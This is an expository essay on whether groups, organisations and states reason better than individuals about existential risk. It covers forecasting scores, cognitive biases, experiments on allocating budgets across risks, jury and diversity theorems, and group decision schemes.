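# Do organisations and states reason better than individuals about existential risk?

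## What the question asks, and how individuals misjudge existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting how badly people judge rare and extreme dangers. But governments, ministries, companies and expert committees, rather than individuals, decide how much a country spends on tracking asteroids or whether a laboratory may work on a dangerous virus. These bodies can pool knowledge and follow procedures in a way no single person can. However, their members make the same mistakes as other people, and they answer to voters, owners or superiors who have concerns other than human survival. Scholars disagree about which of these facts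 matters most.

The definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which adds the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. A catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild would qualify. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be an existential catastrophe if humans, or successors relevantly like them, lived equally well on other planets.

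A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one, and writers set different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets only the first. The forecasting studies use the stricter figure, defining a global catastrophe as an event or period of at most five years in which more than 10% of humanity dies. The Second World War falls well short of that threshold.

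Such events are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability from past cases alone. For natural hazards, there is at least a long record of survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, but also cites the objection that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways early humans were not. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have no comparable record, so anyone estimating their risk has to use judgement.

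### Accurate beliefs and good choices

Reasoning well can mean believing accurately or choosing wisely, and a group may do one without the other. Suppose a health ministry correctly estimates the chance of a severe pandemic at 2% a year and wants to protect the population. If it buys no masks because they come out of this year's budget and the pandemic probably won't arrive this year, its beliefs are accurate but its choice is poor. Conversely, a city council that greatly overestimates the risk of an earthquake may choose well by luck, if it strengthens its bridges and the work is worth the money even at the true, much lower risk.

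A rational person holds probabilities that fit the evidence, which shows in their accuracy over many questions. They also choose the action that best serves their aims, given those probabilities. Their choices are harder to judge than their beliefs because the judgement depends on their aims. A minister who cares only about the next election may neglect a once-in-a-century danger without reasoning badly, however bad the result for everyone else.

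Most evidence about groups bears on either their beliefs or their choices, but not both. A forecasting tournament measures what the forecasters believe, but not what they would do with a budget. The minutes of a crisis committee record a choice, from which historians must infer what the members believed.

### What counts as a group

The simplest kind of group is a statistical group, in which people judge a question separately, without discussion, and someone combines their judgements by a rule, such as taking the median. A deliberating group, such as a jury, discusses the question before it judges or decides. Discussion lets members share what they know, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the rest.

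Besides discussion, an organisation has standing procedures, a division of labour, a chain of command and records that remain when employees leave. A state is a collection of organisations with the power to tax and to compel, under leaders who must keep the support of a public or of a ruling circle. Findings about one kind of group do not automatically apply to another. For example, the median of 200 guesses about an election may be close to the result, but that is weak evidence about how a cabinet will behave in a crisis.

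Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, similarly sort the influences on the governance of catastrophic risk into a micro level of individual and interpersonal factors, a meso level of organisations and institutions, and a macro level of society, culture and economics. They attribute part of the failure to address such risks to individual psychology, and raise the possibility that better-arranged institutions could counter it. This meso-level remedy would work only if the institutions did not have the same fault as the individuals.

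### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasters' accuracy requires a measure. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

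The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by December, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if they sign and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if they do not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

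The squaring has a purpose. A forecaster who really believes 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, which is 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% would bring an expected score of 0.20, and retreating to 50% would bring 0.25. Honesty is the best policy, and no other number does as well. (Some studies add up the squared distances for both outcomes, the event and its absence, which doubles every figure.)

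The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of some disaster this year and another gives 1 in 10,000. If the disaster does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. That difference is too small to notice, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100 and they ought to recommend very different budgets. Only a long run of such questions could show which forecaster is more accurate. And if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

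So researchers often fall back on people who have done well at other questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of several research groups that ran separate tournaments on the same questions. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of what predicts forecasting skill, the questions covered periods from a few weeks to several months ahead. The project identified its most skilled forecasters and gave their judgements extra weight when it combined forecasts.

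In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters it recruited for a tournament on existential risk have a record "over short time horizons". It is unknown whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers also do not know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, so the tournament's median figures for extinction by 2100, 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, could be too high or too low.

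### Four errors of individual judgement

To judge whether groups reason better than individuals about existential risk, we need to know how well individuals do. Most of the evidence comes from the "heuristics and biases" programme in psychology, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Heuristics are mental shortcuts that usually give a decent answer quickly, and biases are the systematic errors they produce. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied the programme to existential risk. As he acknowledged, there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk at the time, so his case rests on experiments about dice, birds and causes of death.

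One such shortcut is availability, where people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people estimated how many deaths various causes produce. They judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers, and people's errors closely matched the selective reporting, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

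Yudkowsky infers that people will tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, since no one can recall an example. He cites research on flood plains, where residents seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nathan and Hyams similarly argue that anyone who estimates risk by counting past instances will give too little weight to an outcome that would leave no one alive to count it.

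The inference is plausible but not secure, because the same 1978 participants severely overestimated the rare causes of death. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as a general tendency: people overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. When someone has to put a percentage on extinction, the lack of any precedent may lower their estimate, while a reluctance to write 0.001% may raise it. The laboratory work does not settle which effect is stronger. The same paper notes that this reluctance can also affect combined estimates, so averaging across a statistical group may not remove the problem.

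The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 undergraduates a real bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The second is the first with a green added at the start, so it can't appear without the first appearing too. At any given starting point, the shorter sequence has a chance of about 0.8% and the longer one about 0.5%. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer one, presumably because it has more green in it and so seems more typical of the die.

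This version put money at stake and left little room for misreading, which counters the objection that people in such studies merely understand "probable" in some everyday sense. Professionals make this mistake too. At a congress on forecasting, one group of analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

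The fallacy can also, less obviously, lead people to underestimate existential risk. People overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each all occur only 48% of the time, while seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each produce at least one disaster 52% of the time. Extinction is like the second case, since any one of several causes would be enough. A reassurance that depends on treaties holding, inspectors noticing and a defence arriving in time is like the first, and each added detail makes it sound safer even though it lowers the chance that everything will go as described.

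Irrelevant numbers can also shift people's estimates. In the standard demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not change the effect. People seem to start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting too soon.

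A similar but far larger effect may have occurred when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction. Asking for an answer in the form "1 in X", after listing examples such as the odds of dying by lightning, produced estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than asking for a percentage. The answer format and the examples changed together, so anchoring on the examples is only one possible explanation. Still, it is hard to tell what people believed when their estimates depend so heavily on how the question is asked.

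Yudkowsky connects anchoring with poor calibration because experts often give a best guess before a range, and if they adjust outward from the guess and stop too early, the range is too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer. About 20 of 1,000 true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, feedback and a long explanation of calibration cut the share falling outside from 34% to 19%, still nearly ten times the expected 2%. In another study, people picked the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were correct. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time.

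That last figure matters because reassurances about catastrophe tend to be stated as odds like these. Yudkowsky suggests reading an expert's "a million to one" as something nearer 20 to 1, unless it comes from actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model. He admits that this conversion is rough. People who misjudge trivia at long odds may do better in their own field, but he also cites seven well-known geotechnical engineers who estimated the height at which an embankment would fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it.

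Scope neglect affects how people value outcomes more than how they estimate probabilities. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People are only slightly more sensitive to scale when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a risk about 600 times greater raised what people would pay from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. Someone with this bias could have accurate beliefs about two catastrophes, one a hundred times deadlier than the other, and still spend nearly the same on preventing each.

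Whether that is an error when the larger catastrophe is extinction depends partly on one's ethics. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of how bad the general public thinks human extinction would be, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills, and so is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. People who hold this view are not showing scope neglect when they judge the two to be similarly bad. Others count the loss of all future generations and think extinction is vastly worse. Ethical differences do not explain, however, why people would pay slightly less to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

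Yudkowsky warns against using a list of biases like this just to dismiss opponents' arguments. Almost any unwelcome claim about the future can be linked to some known bias, and a reader who looks for biases only in opponents' arguments becomes harder to correct. The chance of an asteroid strike has to be estimated from astronomy and the historical record, not from the psychology of the people who worry about it.

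### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Applying the experiments above to extinction requires extrapolation. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested people on extinction directly. Participants could read every relevant probability on the screen, so any mistakes came from how they chose rather than from what they believed about the risks.

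The task is unusual because humanity has to survive every existential risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances. For two risks with survival chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the joint chance is 0.45. Adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Adding 0.1 to the first raises it only to 1.0 × 0.5, or 0.50, even though that removes the first risk completely. The gain in the joint chance is the increase for one risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others, so the same increase helps most when it is applied to the worst risk. By contrast, a charity that wants as many of its independent projects as possible to succeed gains equally from adding 0.1 to any project's chance of success.

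The results can look strange. In an example from Elga and colleagues, two catastrophes have survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because 9% of 40% is larger than 4% of 80%.

In this model, each risk has a starting survival chance, *s*, and an "addressability", *a*, the amount that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. Spending a share *v* of the budget on the risk raises its survival chance to *s + av*. The best division depends on the ratio *s/a*, called complacency. A low ratio means the risk is dangerous, cheap to reduce, or both. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two risks share the money, and so on until the budget runs out. Risks with high ratios may get nothing.

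Suppose two risks have survival chances of 0.2 and 0.3, and an addressability of 0.5 each. Their ratios of survival chance to addressability are 0.4 and 0.6. The first fifth of the budget goes to the worse risk and the rest is split evenly, so the final division is 60 to 40 and the joint survival chance is 25%. An even split would give 24.75%, only slightly less. With survival chances of 0.9 and 0.1 and an addressability of 0.08 each, the whole budget should go to the second risk, which gives a joint survival chance of 16.2%, compared with 13.2% for an even split. How much a bad division lowers the chance of survival therefore varies a good deal from case to case.

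For the first experiment, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States through an online platform, and 783 completed it and passed an attention check. Each participant played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. The director had a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent disasters, and was told how likely each disaster was and how far the money could reduce that probability. Each participant worked through six of the 120 versions of the problem.

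Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which for three options runs from 0, when everything goes to one, to about 1.10, when each gets a third. The best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. This gap may overstate how evenly individuals spread the money, because the comparison appears to use the average division for each problem. If half the participants back one risk and half back another, their average looks balanced even though no individual's division is.

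The other finding does not have this weakness. Participants gave more money to risks that money could reduce, as they should, but responded much too little to how dangerous each risk already was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule that gives separate weights to survival chances and addressability. The best divisions corresponded to weights of 3.63 on survival chances and 2.98 on addressability, and the participants' divisions to weights of 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it deserved and survival chances about a quarter. They had not simply misread the goal as maximising the sum of the survival chances. That would have meant putting all the money on the most addressable risk, and a model of that kind fitted their choices poorly.

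A second experiment tested whether awkward arithmetic explained these results, using new participants and two new presentations of the same problems. One, with 797 people in the final sample, described the effect of money as a rise in the chance of avoiding each disaster. The other, with 492, also stated the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which spared participants most of the calculation. Neither presentation helped. The divisions correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those of the first experiment, and the weight on survival chances fell further, to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems mostly to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check, against about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues also report that average allocations did not differ between presentations, but the three shares always add up to the whole budget, so that result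 was guaranteed and the evidence comes from the correlations and fitted weights.

The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the experiment repeated with policymakers before anyone draws strong conclusions about how societies should act. In the problems participants were given, the last million dollars did as much good as the first. Outside the experiment it usually does less, which is a reason to spread money around, so the participants' habit of doing so may serve them better there.

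People choose badly when they compare projects one at a time by risk reduction per dollar. The researchers propose that an adviser should show them several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk that any catastrophe occurs. The decision-maker then only has to pick the largest reduction. Someone must calculate these reductions beforehand, which a ministry with a staff of analysts can arrange more easily than a person working alone.

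## The view that groups and institutions correct individual error

The participants in the budget experiments worked alone with nobody checking their reasoning, which officials seldom do. Several people read an estimate of pandemic risk before a minister acts on it, and optimists about institutions think this process removes many individual errors. People err in different directions, so combining their judgements cancels part of the error. They also notice one another's mistakes, and an organisation can make them take steps they would skip on their own.

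### Combining votes and estimates

An early argument that groups correct individual error is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The theorem assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half. It also assumes that the members are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach a correct majority (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

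Suppose eleven advisers vote on whether a new virus can spread between people, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority (at least six) will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of the psychology of group decisions, cites studies of skin and breast cancer in which the majority verdict of doctors who judged independently was more accurate than the best single doctor's.

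Voting helps only if members are right more often than wrong. In the die experiment described earlier, 65% of the students bet on the worse sequence. If eleven such students had settled the bet by a vote, without discussion, a majority would have backed that sequence about 85% of the time. Voting can also do harm when members differ in ability. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The group could give the expert's vote more weight, but Bang and Frith report that small groups tend to treat all their members as equally able.

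Risk assessments usually call for a number rather than a yes or no. For numbers there is another result, which the social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls the diversity prediction theorem: crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity. If *c* is the average of *n* guesses, *s*ᵢ is each person's guess and *θ* is the true value, then

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

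Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60 when the true value is 25. Their average guess is 30, which misses by 5, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. Diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean, here the average of 400, 100 and 900, or 466.7. Subtracting diversity from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

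The theorem is a piece of algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses, even if the group's members are incompetent or have copied from one another. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over everyone gives the two squared terms, and the cross term vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero. The squared error of the average guess is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree.

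Page applies the formula to the best-known case, an ox-weight guessing competition that Francis Galton analysed in 1907. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a 2023 critique of Page's theorems, points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles. Lowering the average individual error lowers the maximum possible crowd error, but raising diversity does not guarantee a more accurate crowd. For example, changing the guess of 60 above to 90 raises diversity from 467 to 1,267, but it raises the average individual error by more, to 1,492, so the crowd error increases from 25 to 225.

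Diversity helps when it comes from different sources of information or methods that are each reasonably good. Page's example is the $1 million prize that Netflix offered in 2006 for improving its film recommendations by 10%. The best of one team's 107 statistical models achieved a 6.8% improvement. Combining the models achieved 8.4%, and the team passed 10% only after merging with others. However, these teams could check their predictions against a huge stock of real ratings and drop whatever did not work, which nobody can do with predictions of human extinction.

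### Solving problems together

Averaging does not require people to talk to each other. To test whether discussion helps, economists have given the same tasks to individuals and to small groups. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, review these experiments and conclude that biases and cognitive limits affect groups less. As a result, groups often act more selfishly in games against other players, and they make fewer mistakes in tasks that have a correct answer and no opponent.

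One such task is the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman's most famous test of the conjunction fallacy. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the question to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some worked alone, while others could discuss it in pairs or trios before writing their own answers. Some received $2 whatever they answered, and others received $4 only if they answered correctly.

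| Share choosing the wrong answer | Alone | In pairs | In trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| Flat payment, if one person's insight were enough | – | 34% | 20% |
| Paid for the correct answer | 33% | 13% | 10% |
| Paid for the correct answer, if one person's insight were enough | – | 11% | 4% |

The second and fourth rows show psychologists' "truth wins" benchmark, which assumes that anyone who sees the answer can convince the others, so a group fails only when every member misses it. With 58% of individuals failing, a pair should fail 0.58 × 0.58, or 34%, of the time. The real groups did worse than the benchmark, so some students who would have answered correctly alone must have failed to persuade their partners or been talked out of the right answer. Even so, groups of three students made far fewer mistakes than students working alone.

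The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Only 16 trios worked for the $4 reward, and the significance tests count every student as a separate observation, although partners tended to give the same answer. The error rate also depended on the wording, falling to 36% among unrewarded individuals when the experimenters deleted the word "single" from Linda's description. Larger groups still had lower error rates with that wording.

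The same three economists tested something closer to risk assessment, revising a probability in light of evidence. In *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (2007), the computer puts six cards on the left of a screen and six on the right, in one of two equally likely arrangements. In the first, the left side has four black cards and two white, and the right side has six black. In the second, the left side has two black and four white, and the right side has six white. The player draws a card from the left, puts it back, learns which colour pays, and draws again from either side.

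Suppose the first card comes from the left side and is black, and black pays. The chance of the first state is now two-thirds, so the next card is black with probability 6/9 if drawn from the right side and 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) if drawn from the left. The player should therefore switch to the right, even though the left has just produced a winning card. If the first card is white and black pays, the probabilities are 4/9 for the left and 3/9 for the right, so the player should stay with the left despite the losing card. Many individuals got this wrong. Pairs and trios made fewer errors, and errors fell with group size in every version the experimenters gave to groups.

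Other puzzles show similar gains. Bang and Frith report that only 10–20% of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a logic problem, against about 70% of groups. People also retain some of what they learn in a group when they next work alone. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, a 2006 study of code-breaking, used a harder test, comparing each group with the best of an equal number of people working separately. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best individual, with no difference between the three sizes. Pairs did worse than these larger groups.

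Groups have a smaller advantage over individuals when no one can demonstrate the right answer. In *Suggested further reading*, a supplement to their review, Charness and Sutter list two experiments on whether choices between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Neither found a systematic difference between groups and individuals. Among experiments on how much risk people accept, some found groups more cautious, one found them bolder, and one found no difference.

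Existential risk involves problems of both kinds. An analyst can show colleagues that adding a detail to a story makes it less probable, or that one budget gives humanity a lower chance of survival than another. Nobody can similarly demonstrate that the yearly chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 0.1% rather than 1%. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that groups correct faulty reasoning than that they produce accurate estimates.

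### What procedures add

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that organisations avoid errors better than individuals because they "naturally think more slowly and have the power to impose orderly procedures" (reproduced in LeadershipNow, 2011). He argued that an intuition does not feel wrong to the person who has it, and that people under stress do not welcome more doubt. Onlookers are less busy and more open to information, so they see the mistake coming more easily. An organisation can make sure that there are onlookers, and give them checklists and a shared vocabulary for naming errors. Kahneman compared an organisation to a factory that produces judgements and decisions and, like any factory, needs quality control.

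Blinder and Morgan (2005) partly tested the claim about slowness in *Are two heads better than one?*. Princeton students, working alone and in committees, acted as central bankers steering a simulated economy and solved a statistical problem about drawing from an urn. Committees made better decisions on average in both tasks, whether they decided by majority or unanimity, and they were no slower. However, the study measured speed by how much information the students gathered before acting, not by minutes of thought, so the committees may still have thought harder about the information they had. Their results did not match what the average, median or best member would have done, which suggests that the discussion itself contributed. In a follow-up, *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that committees of eight barely outperformed committees of four and that appointing a leader did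 not help.

A checklist works by making people take steps that intuition would let them skip. A ministry could require its analysts to list every route to a disaster before estimating the total risk, so that they are less likely to underestimate it. It could also make them write down a range before a best guess, so that the guess does not act as an anchor. Slogans can help a little in the same way. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* describes "cognitive repairs", practices that offset a known bias, and gives the example of Wall Street traders warning one another not to confuse brains with a bull market. The slogan reminds a trader who has had a good year to ask how everyone else did.

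Another simple way for groups to reduce error is to agree on what their words mean. Bang and Frith describe a 1951 estimate in which American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, put the question to his colleagues, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A rule requiring numbers would have revealed this disagreement before the estimate went out.

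Division of labour lets an organisation know more than any of its members. Nobody can master virology, reactor design and orbital mechanics, but a government can employ specialists in each and send every question to the right one. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system. Members learn who knows what, pass new information to the relevant specialist and go back to that person when they need it. If the specialist's information turns out to be bad, colleagues can start asking someone else. This correction happens quickly in a business that deals with the same problems every week, but a weak specialist may keep the job for decades in a field where the feared event has never happened.

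Accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, can make people more careful. In one experiment in Charness and Sutter's supplement, participants made risky choices for themselves and another person. Those who might later have to explain their choices face to face showed less loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. People also work harder when they fear being the group's weakest member. However, Bang and Frith describe how accountability can backfire. People who have not yet taken a position may drift towards the majority view, and those who have may spend their time defending their original position. Accountability probably helps most when people have to justify their reasoning before they know which conclusion their superiors favour.

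Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging consensus. This ensures that someone states the opposing case, but listeners tend to give it less weight than they would if the speaker believed it, possibly because the advocate argues with less confidence. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, makes real disagreement easier to express. Members send their opinions and reasons privately to a moderator, who circulates an anonymous summary. The members then revise their views, and the process repeats until they agree or reach a set stopping point. Bang and Frith report that the method has produced better decisions than unstructured discussion on a variety of tasks.

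Organisations can correct their members' errors in ways that a person working alone cannot, but many don't use such methods. Asked if there was any hope for organisations when individuals are so irrational, Kahneman replied that he was "much more optimistic" about organisations because they can put systems in place, according to McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*. But he was scathing about the ones he had seen. At a conference reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he spoke of "the amount of folly" in how large organisations run, and of their "stupid procedures".

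### When members make the same mistakes

The case for pooling is strongest when errors are independent, and in practice they seldom are. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if errors are as often too high as too low) and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. Adding up *n* errors gives a total with variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

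σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors of 100 members are uncorrelated, the variance of their average estimate is a hundredth of one person's, and the typical error is a tenth. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 30.7% and the typical error to 55%, which makes the 100 members about as accurate as three independent ones. Even a million members would leave the typical error at about 55%. Nearly halving the error is still a considerable gain, and a small committee can get most of it, since ten members reduce the error to 61%.

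The formula leaves out any error that the members make in the same direction on average. Page's slides give a fuller version, which adds the square of this average bias to the variance. The bias does not shrink as the group grows. For example, engineers might underestimate the height of a flood by 3 metres on average, with independent individual errors of about 4 metres. One engineer's typical error would then be 5 metres. Averaging 100 engineers' estimates would remove nearly all of the individual error, but the group's typical error would still be just over 3 metres, and a wall built to the average estimate would be too low.

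A secret ballot does not make voters independent in the sense Condorcet's jury theorem requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same witness, method or mistaken textbook. If one of them is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, and the others are more likely to be wrong too. One response is to ask whether votes are independent given the shared evidence. But Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, can then fail, because some bodies of evidence lead most people to be wrong more often than right.

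Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. They assume only that evidence helps people more often than it misleads them, and conclude that large groups are better than small ones but remain fallible. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right in those cases and a 30% chance in the rest. A single voter is then right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right in almost all the cases where the evidence is good and almost none of the others, so adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

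The remedy is to choose members with different evidence and habits of thought. Bang and Frith distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in age, gender or culture, from functional diversity, which is differences in how people represent and solve problems. Identity diversity can encourage functional diversity, and unfamiliar colleagues prompt people to reconsider their position. Groups also gain from mixing people who refine the first good idea with people who keep looking for others. A few members who search widely may be enough, since a swarm of 10,000 honeybees has only 300 to 500 scouts. But people who differ too much misunderstand one another or cannot agree, and they find it harder to tell who is competent.

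Page makes a bolder claim, based on simulations in which problem-solvers took turns improving a solution. Groups of twenty picked at random almost always outperformed the twenty best, because the best tended to get stuck in the same places. The result holds only if all the problem-solvers are competent and the problem is hard, so it does not support replacing virologists with randomly chosen citizens. The 2023 critique argues that the theorem behind the result uses impressive mathematics to present a trivial fact, and that it cannot support the political conclusions others have drawn from it.

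Discussion improves individual judgements by giving each member access to the others' sources, but afterwards everyone relies on much the same sources, so their remaining errors are more alike. An organisation can get some of the benefits of both diversity and discussion by collecting separate estimates before and after the meeting.

For existential risk, the correlation between individuals' errors, *r*, is unknown. A weather service can calculate how strongly its forecasters' errors are correlated by comparing their past forecasts with the actual weather. A panel on extinction can measure only how much its members disagree, and close agreement may mean either that they have all understood the evidence or that they have all relied on the same few papers.

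## The view that groups repeat or enlarge individual bias

When most members of a group make the same mistake, averaging their judgements does not remove it. Pessimists about groups also argue that the process of agreeing on an answer can strengthen a bias that members share, so that a committee ends up more biased than the people who sit on it.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, searched for studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases, and sorted the biases into three kinds. A "sin of imprecision" is a judgement that breaks a rule of logic or probability theory, as in the conjunction fallacy. A "sin of commission" is the use of information that should not count, such as a defendant's looks or money already sunk into a failing project. A "sin of omission" is the neglect of information that should count,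 such as how rare a disease is when a patient tests positive.

The results showed no simple pattern. Groups gave more weight than individuals to sunk costs but showed slightly less hindsight bias. On framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a problem mentions gains or losses, one study found groups more biased than individuals, another less biased, and a third no different. Amplification was the most common result but did not predominate, and seven of the 15 biases were each examined in only one study. Comparing groups with individuals is also hard because an experiment with 200 people yields only 50 groups of four, so an effect of the same size is harder to detect among groups. This can make groups look less prone to sins of commission, and more prone to sins of omission, than they are.

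### How a decision rule changes the size of a bias

Since counting studies could not settle the matter, Kerr and colleagues turned to a model that the psychologist James Davis had published in 1973. It starts with the share of individuals, *p*, who favour an option. If *r* people form a group at random, the chance that exactly *k* of them favour it is

*r*! / (*k*!(*r* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʳ⁻ᵏ

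A table called a social decision scheme then gives the chance that a group with a given starting split will choose each option. Multiplying the probability of each split by the chance that it leads to a particular option, then adding the results, gives the share of groups that choose that option. The scheme covers everything that happens between the first opinions and the final decision, including persuasion, bullying and fatigue, so it need not match the group's official voting rule.

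Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and 60% of people lean towards the wrong one. The share of eleven-member groups that choose the wrong answer depends heavily on the scheme:

| How the group settles | Groups choosing the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the members | 60% |
| The majority wins | 75% |
| Every answer with at least one supporter has an equal chance | 50% |
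| One supporter of the right answer is enough | 0.4% |
| One supporter of the wrong answer is enough | over 99.9% |

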